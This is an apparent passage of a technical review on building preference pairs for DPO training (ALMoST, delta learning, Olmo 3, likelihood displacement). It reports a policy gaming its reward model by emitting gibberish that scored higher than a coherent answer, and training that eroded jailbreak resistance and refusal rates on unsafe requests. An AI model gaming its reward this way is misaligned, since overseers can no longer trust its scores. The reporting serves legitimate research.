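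To measure what the filters contributed, Kim and colleagues trained reward models with and without them and tested each on helpfulness comparisons that people had made for Anthropic.

| How the better answer is picked | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on constructed pairs, both filters | 65.2 |
| The same without the StackExchange check | 63.3 |
| The same without the keyword and length filter | 55.5 |
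| Reward model trained on StackExchange pairs only | 63.7 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.4 |

Without the keyword and length filter, the reward model did worse than a rule that only counts characters. The model trained on the filtered pairs beat the StackExchange model alone by only 1.5 points, so the assumed ranking added little to what the votes could already provide. However, a reward model trained on 11,738 of Anthropic's own single-turn comparisons also reached 65.2%.

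Neither part of the first filter checks facts. Asked which language is most widely spoken in South America, LLaMA-7B answered "Spanish." The top-ranked set-up also named Spanish, but it gave the language 410 million speakers, added 17.7 million in Brazil and gave a total of 537 million. The length rule favours the second answer because it is longer, even though its figures don't add up.

### From ranked pairs to an assistant

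Kim and colleagues had the top-ranked set-up write four answers at each turn of a conversation and kept the one to which the finished reward model gave the highest reward, a method called rejection sampling. Another copy of LLaMA-30B played the user. They trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on the resulting 19,752 examples, then tuned it with PPO against the same reward model.

After SFT alone, rejection sampling raised the model's win rate against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4, from 40.0% to 54.3%. The prompt mattered even more. Without rejection sampling, using Askell and colleagues' conversations in the prompt instead of the rewritten ones lowered the win rate from 40.0% to 15.0%.

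Three workers also compared the final model, ALMoST, with other 7B assistants on the 80 questions. It won 55.0% of the time against Alpaca, which Stanford trained on InstructGPT's answers, and 58.5% (58.8% in the body of the paper) against Dolly-v2, which Databricks trained on 15,000 examples written by people. Against Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, it won 25% of the time and tied 25%.

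The constructed pairs made ALMoST more pleasant to talk to, but the last training step, PPO, lowered its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25%. The untuned LLaMA-7B scored 31.3%, and ALMoST scored 31.5% after SFT and 28.9% after PPO.

### Pairs from GPT-4 and its predecessors

Unlike ALMoST, *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) used commercial models. For 52,000 instructions from the dataset behind Alpaca, it paired answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

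Xu and colleagues ranked GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT by their results on AlpacaEval, a public test in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 beat InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 83.5%, and ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4%. The labels therefore still depended on a judge, but it had ranked the three models once instead of judging every training pair. Xu and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4 label a dataset of five million examples would cost $150,000.

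They trained the untuned LLaMA-7B with DPO separately on each pairing and measured each model's AlpacaEval win rate against a LLaMA-7B trained with SFT on ChatGPT's answers. The win rate was 59.6% for GPT-4 over InstructGPT, 56.0% for GPT-4 over ChatGPT, and 48.6% for ChatGPT over InstructGPT. The first two pairings have the same chosen answers, so the 3.6-point difference comes from InstructGPT's worse rejected answers, although with 805 instructions it could also be chance. Replacing GPT-4 with ChatGPT as the source of the chosen answers lowered the win rate by 11 points, so the quality of the chosen answer still mattered even though both models were far better than LLaMA-7B.

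The main comparison was between DPO and more SFT. Each model in the table started from a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the percentages are win rates against that starting model. WizardLM is a second test set, with 218 prompts, and GPT-4 also scored the answers to those.

| Further training | AlpacaEval (%) | WizardLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 65.1 | 71.3 |
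| One pass of DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Three passes of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| Three passes of SFT, then one pass of DPO | 77.3 | 80.6 |

After one pass, each method led on one of the two tests. The last two rows give stronger evidence for DPO. Xu and colleagues report that SFT had converged after three passes. A single pass of DPO on the same GPT-4 answers, now paired with InstructGPT's, then improved both results. They did not report a fourth pass of SFT, which would have been the natural control.

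A larger experiment included something close to that control. Orca 13B, a Microsoft model already trained on many of GPT-4's answers, beat ChatGPT in 50.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. More SFT on GPT-4's answers left it at 50.4%, while DPO on pairs that preferred GPT-4's answers to InstructGPT's raised it to 55.0%. On the WizardLM prompts, however, both versions beat ChatGPT in 51.0% of comparisons.

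Xu and colleagues also tried a reward model and PPO on the constructed pairs, as Kim and colleagues had. The resulting model wrote gibberish and won no comparisons. When asked to make a fried rice recipe vegan, it produced a string of broken words that received a reward of 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a coherent recipe from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model relied on superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. DPO worked on the same pairs without special tuning.

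### Easy pairs first

Xu and colleagues expected a pair to be easier to learn from when one generator was much stronger than the other. They therefore tested a curriculum that began with pairs in which GPT-4's response was preferred over InstructGPT's and steadily raised the share of harder pairs, ChatGPT over InstructGPT, from zero to 100% over one pass through the data.

Training on easy pairs before hard ones won 72.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 70.4% with easy pairs only and 68.8% with the order reversed. On the WizardLM prompts, the reversed order did best, with 74.1% against 71.3% for easy-to-hard and 66.2% for easy pairs only. In a second version, GPT-4 wrote every chosen answer, and the rejected answers came first from InstructGPT and then from ChatGPT. In this version, the reversed order won more often than easy-to-hard on AlpacaEval (70.1% to 67.3%) and less often on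 WizardLM (72.7% to 75.0%).

The results only weakly support any particular order, because the differences are small and the best order depends on the test. The paper concludes that starting with easy pairs helps, but in the first version the harder pairs also had worse chosen answers, so difficulty was not the only thing that changed.

### Two small models and no judge

In most of these experiments, the chosen answers came from a model much stronger than the one being trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that used strong models at every step, and changed only how the preference pairs were made.

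The original Tülu 3 recipe has about 271,000 prompts. A pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answers them, and GPT-4o scores the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improves Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that has been through SFT only.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, the starting model and DPO, and made the pairs in three steps.

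1. They removed about 6,000 duplicate prompts, which left 264,806.
2. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, answered every prompt, and its answers became the chosen ones.
3. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next smaller model in the family, answered the same prompts, and its answers became the rejected ones.

Doing without a judge saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation, and generating the answers took about 6% of the computation that the original recipe used. Geng and colleagues built two more datasets the same way, one from a smaller pair of Qwen models and one from two Llama models, and evaluated everything on 11 benchmarks.

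| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model behind the chosen answers | Average after training | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

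MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, with MATH much the harder of the two. AlpacaEval 2 is a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. The best of the three cheap datasets matched the expensive one. Its 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and the models trained on the two datasets are level on average across the other ten benchmarks.

The gains varied by benchmark. TruthfulQA scores rose from 46.8 to 57.7, and scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 71.3 to 78.6. Scores on two reasoning tests barely changed, and one of the two coding scores fell slightly with every dataset, including Tülu 3's own.

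The chosen answers were worse than those in the original Tülu 3 data, averaging 3.98 against 4.44 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Whether they were better than the trained model's own answers depends on the subject. Qwen 2.5 3B matches Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average but scores 63.1 on MATH, twice as high, so the trained model could have learned some mathematics by imitating its answers.

GSM8K is a cleaner case. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on it and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2, both below the 76.0 of the model they were used to help train. That model's score still rose, to 81.5 and 79.8 respectively. The DPO loss allows such a gain but does not guarantee it, and Curci and colleagues later tried to replicate the result and failed.

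Geng and colleagues got a similar result from a second starting point, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training it on prompts from its own preference data, with answers from the same two Qwen models, raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 pairs, which relied on much stronger models. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, also worked on the Tülu prompts and reached 62.4.

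### How good the size rule is

To check the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, using the instructions from Tülu 3. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer, as the size rule does, in 80.5% of the pairs. They then trained a second model on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels. Its average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 of the model trained with labels from the size rule.

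Most of that difference again comes from AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o tends to choose longer answers, and the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, which the benchmark penalises. GPT-4o's labels gave a better TruthfulQA score (62.4 against 57.7) but a worse MATH score (40.6 against 42.6).

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a stronger judge removed the advantage of constructed labels, but here even GPT-4o's labels did not improve the average. This may be because many of the disputed pairs were close in quality, so their labels mattered little. GPT-4o's labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that its predecessor, GPT-4, agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time.

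When they read through the pairs, they found that the larger model wasn't consistently better in any one way. Sometimes only the 3B model had solved the problem. In other pairs it gave more detail, or wrote out its reasoning where the 1.5B model gave just an answer. The chosen answers were shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. A preference for long answers therefore can't explain the gains.

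The size rule does not work for every pair of sizes. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap grew to roughly half a point on GPT-4o's scale, then levelled off. Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when trained to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or the 14B model. In both cases, the rejected answers came from a model much stronger than the one being trained.

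The rule can also fail for a particular trait even when it holds for quality in general. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, meaning specially written prompts more often get it to answer harmful requests. On three tests of resistance to such prompts, where higher is better, the 3B model averages 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect it learned this weakness from the chosen answers.

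That can only be part of the explanation. The chosen answers in the Llama pairs came from the more resistant model, but the score still fell to 82.0. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues think the prompts, which all these datasets share, are partly responsible.

### Size-ranked pairs in Olmo 3

The largest published use of the recipe is in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The paper cites SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, as a precedent for pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. Olmo 3 is not an independent test of Geng and Ivison's idea, because both worked on it.

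The Olmo 3 Think team had a practical reason to avoid a judge. The usual method draws answers from a wide pool of models, and few models at the time made their reasoning available. The team instead used two models from the same family. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched on, wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Because the two models differ in size 53-fold, there is much less doubt about which answer is better than with Geng and colleagues' Qwen models, which differ twofold.

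The team removed chosen answers on off-limits topics and those in which the model revealed its identity. They did not filter the rejected answers, reasoning that mistakes in them might make the contrast more useful.

To test whether the rejected answers were needed, they took a development version of the 7B model that had already gone through SFT and compared further SFT on the chosen answers alone with DPO on the pairs. The table shows four of the ten benchmarks included in the average. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

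| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| With more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| With DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

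More SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on pairs with the same chosen answers raised the average by 2.6 points. The improvement was largest in mathematics and coding. DPO lowered the IFEval score slightly more than SFT did.

Oddly, imitation hurt even though Qwen3 32B was better than the 7B model on every one of these benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues guess that the model had already learned from better examples in its earlier SFT data, so these answers were no longer worth copying. The experiment therefore supports Geng and colleagues' claim that a contrast can teach a model when imitation cannot. It doesn't test their further claim that the chosen answers can come from a model no stronger than the one in training.

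The benefit carried over to the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. In one set of runs on the 7B model, the average was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when DPO came between the two. The DPO model also solved more competition problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts per problem. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. The averages come from single runs, so small differences may not replicate.

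### Combining the size rule with a judge

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team used both kinds of label. The size-ranked pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off. For the judged pairs, the team first updated the older recipe with newer generators and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The resulting models were no better than models trained on the older OLMo 2 pairs, and sometimes worse.

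Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new generators were too good. When nearly every model in the pool writes a strong answer, the best and second-best hardly differ. To widen the gap, they required every set of answers sent to the judge to include some from weaker models, and they always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. The judge still decided the label, but the choice of generators largely ensured a real difference between the answers. The team describes these changes as critical and reports that the judged pairs and the size-ranked pairs each added something the other did not.

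A third group of pairs covered longer conversations. The team extended existing prompts with follow-up questions or related exchanges, and the two conversations in each pair differed only in the assistant's last reply. The team again labeled the larger or newer model's reply as preferred, with Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B in some pairs and GPT-4o over GPT-3.5 in others.

In Geng and colleagues' data the weaker model wrote the longer answers, but here Qwen3 32B wrote longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 also tended to favour long answers, and models trained on the unfiltered pairs became wordy. The team therefore dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the other subsets, because longer answers had been useful for reasoning tasks.

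The effect of prompt choice was hard to predict. Adding more coding prompts made the models worse at coding, presumably because the two answers to each prompt didn't differ in a useful way. More pairs did not always help either, so the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune. They compared nine mixtures of prompts and chose one with 259,922 prompts.

On the finished 7B Instruct model, DPO raised MATH from 65.1 to 79.6 and AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8 to 43.3, but LiveCodeBench fell from 20.0 to 18.8. On the 32B model, MATH rose from 74.4 to 86.6 and AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2 to 69.7, but the average on safety tests fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Both models trained on all three groups of pairs at once, so the scores do not show how much of the change came from the size rule.

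## Why a pair of weak answers can improve a stronger model

Qwen3 32B was much stronger than Olmo 3 7B, so it is easy to believe that its answers helped. The Tülu 3 experiment is more puzzling, because Geng and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter model with answers from models that were, on average, no better than it was. They explain this with the delta learning hypothesis, in which "delta" means the quality gap between the two answers in a pair. Ettinger and colleagues named a stage of Olmo 3's training after it.

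Let μ(x, y) stand for the quality of answer y to prompt x, by whatever measure the developer cares about, and let M be the model in training. Geng and colleagues propose that there are natural pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher μ than the rejected one and which meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen answer is no better than what M can already write, so SFT on it harms M or at best does nothing.
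2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference tuning on the pair makes M better than the chosen answer.

Geng and colleagues claim only that such pairs exist. One convincing example would confirm this, and a failed experiment can't refute it, so the practical question is which pairs work and why. They also credit earlier evidence from Jihan Yao and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of verifiably wrong answers. The chosen answer in each pair was only less wrong than the other, but the models still improved at tasks such as writing biographies.

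### Counting bold headings

To test the hypothesis with an exact measure, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings on the test prompts before they trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
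| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings in the model's answers towards three. DPO on the same answers, preferred over answers with two headings, increased the number to 81.1. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the difference within each pair determined whether the model used more or fewer headings.

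The test meets both conditions, but only under its odd definition of quality. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. It had learned that more headings were better, but not when to stop. SFT also overshot, producing 24.6 headings after training on data with nine, so the model may just pick up this format very easily.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps to explain the overshoot. They assume that the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, p_c and p_r, and work out which model minimises the DPO loss:

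π(y | x) ∝ ( p_c(y | x) / p_r(y | x) )^(1/β) × π₀(y | x)

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they show their working, and that 60% of the chosen answers, 40% of the rejected answers and 70% of the model's own answers before training do so. Imitating the chosen answers would lower the model's share to 60%. The formula gives answers with working a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and answers without it a factor of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, each raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the share of answers with working rises to 84%. When β is 0.1, the power is 10 and the share rises above 99.9%.

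The model can move well past the chosen answers because the formula uses only the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. This ratio doesn't determine when training should stop. Developers normally stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, and the result depends partly on when they do.

The formula cannot produce the figure of 81, because no training answer had nearly that many headings and the ratio is undefined for answers that never occur. The network must have generalised from preferring three headings over two to a broader rule.

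### Small gains on ordinary benchmarks

Two further tests used general quality instead of headings. In one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Both models always picked the most likely next token, so the chosen answers were, by design, exactly as good as the 8B model's output before this training.

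For the other test, the team filtered UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. They removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and called the remainder UltraFeedback-Weak. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Trained model and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | DPO with reversed labels |
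|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback-Weak | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback-Weak | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |

The pattern fits the hypothesis in all three rows, but the gains from DPO are small. When the 8B model learned to prefer its own answers, it gained only 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Its score rose from 78.2 to 80.0 on IFEval but fell from 72.7 to 71.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The damage from SFT is much clearer. After SFT on UltraFeedback-Weak, the 8B model lost 7.8 points, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9 to 8.9. These tests are better evidence that a model can learn from weak answers through DPO without copying their faults than that it improves much by doing so.

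The gain on Tülu-3-8B-SFT was far larger, at 6.2 points. One likely reason is that Meta had already preference-tuned the Llama Instruct models, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT had received no preference tuning.

### The logistic regression proof

Geng and colleagues also proved that a student can learn from two teachers worse than itself, at least in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. In this setting an input x is a list of d random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if the dot product of x with a hidden unit vector θ* is positive, and 0 otherwise. Every model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine a of its angle with θ*:

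accuracy = 1 − arccos(a) / π

A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and a cosine of 0 means guessing. The student starts with cosine a₀. The teacher that supplies the chosen labels has cosine a_c, and the one that supplies the rejected labels has a lower cosine, a_r.

For each input, the two teachers give labels y_c and y_r, and training minimises −( log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x) ). For a single label y, raising log p(y | x) moves the student's vector θ by a multiple of (y − σ(θ · x)) x. Subtracting the rejected term from the chosen term leaves

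update ∝ (y_c − y_r) x

The student's own prediction, σ(θ · x), cancels out of the update. When the teachers agree, the update is zero. When only the chosen teacher gives a 1, the update adds x to the student's vector, and when only the rejected teacher does, it subtracts x.

The inputs that a teacher labels 1 all lie on the side its vector points to, so the average of y × x for one teacher is its unit vector u divided by √(2π). The average update is therefore

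(u_c − u_r) / √(2π)

and the student moves along v = u_c − u_r, the difference between the two teachers' unit vectors.

Whether this helps depends on how the student's cosine with θ* changes. For a student with unit vector u₀, the rate of change at the start is v · θ* − a₀ (u₀ · v). The product v · θ* is simply a_c − a_r. To work out u₀ · v, split each vector into a part along θ* and a part at right angles to it, which is the model's error. The parts along θ* contribute a₀ (a_c − a_r), and the error parts contribute a term called the overlap. Substituting gives

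κ = (a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × overlap

The student improves at first if κ is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

If a₀ = 0.8, a_c = 0.5 and a_r = 0.3, the student is 79.5% accurate and the teachers are 66.7% and 59.7% accurate. If the teachers' errors have nothing in common with the student's, the overlap is 0 and κ = 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The student improves, even though both teachers are much less accurate.

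Now suppose the chosen teacher's error points partly the same way as the student's, with a cosine of 0.2, while the rejected teacher's error is still unrelated to the student's. The student's error has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 and the chosen teacher's has length √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866, so the overlap is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.866 = 0.104. Then κ = 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.104, or about −0.011, and the student gets worse. The student improves only when the cosine is below about 0.17.

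The harm disappears if the rejected teacher shares the student's error to the same extent as the chosen teacher, because the subtraction removes what the two teachers have in common. κ is then about 0.080, slightly higher than with no shared error. An error does the most damage when the student and the chosen teacher both make it and the rejected teacher does not.

Two random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. When d is 2,000, the typical cosine between two random errors is about 0.02, far below the turning point. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would help once d exceeds 2,000.

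A positive κ guarantees only that the first training steps improve the student. The vector v also contains the teachers' errors, which build up as training continues. If all the errors in the example are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 79.5% to only 79.6%, and training indefinitely would lower it to about 55%, below both teachers. If the two teachers share most of their errors, with a cosine of 0.9, more of the errors cancel and the student can reach 80.4%. This suggests one advantage of taking both answers from the same model family, though the proof did not cover model families.

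The proof leaves out a lot. Language models learn from overlapping text and often from each other's output, so their errors do not point in random directions. A misconception shared by the larger models but missing from the smallest would be the harmful case. The simplified loss also has no reference model and gives every disagreement the same weight throughout training, whereas DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the model already orders correctly. The theory predicts that the gain grows with the gap and does not depend on how good the chosen answer is, but experiments on language models do not fully support either prediction.

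### How large the gap must be

GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale. Across the 21 Qwen 2.5 pairings, benchmark scores rose with the gap between the two models' ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then stopped rising. The original Tülu 3 pairs fit the same curve. Their gap was above 0.55, as was the gap between Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, which helps to explain why such different datasets gave such similar results.

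Pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers over the 0.5B model's helped less than the gap between the two models would predict. The 1.5B model was also the only source of chosen answers much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so it seems that the chosen answer must meet a minimum quality, in addition to there being a minimum gap between the two answers.

The team grouped the pairings by the model that wrote the chosen answers, then compared the best DPO result in each group with SFT on the same model's answers. SFT helped only when that model was stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and its gains grew with the model's strength. DPO helped in every group, and its gains mostly stopped growing once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

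The 72B model had six possible partners and the 3B model had two, so taking the best result should have favoured the largest model. This makes the levelling-off more convincing. The comparison is less fair to SFT, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on answers from people and GPT-4o and may have had little left to gain from imitation.

### When both answers become less likely

Two Qwen pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. In both, Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fall during training, which the DPO loss allows.

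In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss goes down. Since probabilities must add up to 1, some other answers become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen ones, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

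Razin and colleagues first produced this displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. In each prompt, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was harmless because the only notable gains were for other spellings of "yes".

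This happens because a model picks words by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each word. The closer the match, the more likely the word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If these vectors had only one coordinate, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, the difference would be −2 − (−3) = +1, so the state would move in the positive direction. "No" would gain on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" would gain on both. Subtraction cancels what two similar words have in common, and the remaining difference can point towards a very different word. The same principle applies to real models, although their vectors have many coordinates and training changes the word vectors too.

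For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S_c is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen answer, and S_r is the same sum over the rejected one, then

CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The team trained models on higher- and lower-scoring groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The probability of the chosen answers rose in the lowest-scoring groups, but higher scores led to larger drops. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this effect.

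The most serious example concerns refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and a judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

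This is a plausible explanation for the failed Qwen pairings. The 72B, 32B and 14B models probably write fairly similar answers, and all of them are much stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues suggest that training made good answers less likely and left the model with worse ones. They did not test this, and the explanation is incomplete, because pairing the 32B model with the 14B one should carry the same risk but did not lower the trained model's score. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

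### The gap or the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues trained the same model as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that how well DPO works depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then built datasets that varied the quality of the chosen answer separately from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The reward scores are negative, and higher is better. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.8 on GSM8K.

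| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answers were identical, while better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was similar. Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points at constant chosen quality, but those figures overstate the effect of the gap because the wide-gap datasets had better chosen answers.

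The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, too, scores varied more on AlpacaEval 2 than on any other benchmark. On GSM8K, five of the six datasets gave nearly the same score. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been large enough to be on the flat part of the curve, but this can't be checked because the two teams used different scales.

Their results also give some support to using weak pairs. In another experiment, they sorted the answers to each prompt into five grades and paired the second-worst with the worst. Training on these pairs from UltraFeedback prompts raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8 and its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1. Pairing the best answers with the worst raised the scores further, to 36.5 and 62.2. With a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the weak pairs raised AlpacaEval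 2 only to 15.2, and IFEval fell from 74.3 to 66.5. They graded the answers relative to one another, not to the trained model's own answers, so neither result shows that the model surpassed the chosen answers it was trained on.

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. They point to a special case of their formula, in which β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model. In that case π₀ cancels and the best model is exactly p_c, the source of the chosen answers. But at the usual values of β, between 0.03 and 0.1, the best model under the same formula goes well beyond p_c. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if the answer is missing from the data, but this doesn't hold in practice for networks that use the same parameters for every answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiment,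 the probability of "Yes" rose even though it was neither the chosen nor the rejected answer.

Their argument is stronger when the rejected answers come from the model in training and are regenerated as it changes. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, DPO then amounts to SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and were within a point of each other on four other benchmarks. In that set-up, a chosen answer worse than the model's own would push the model in the wrong direction. A weak chosen answer can help only if the rejected answer is weaker still, so the rejected answer usually has to come from a source other than the model in training.

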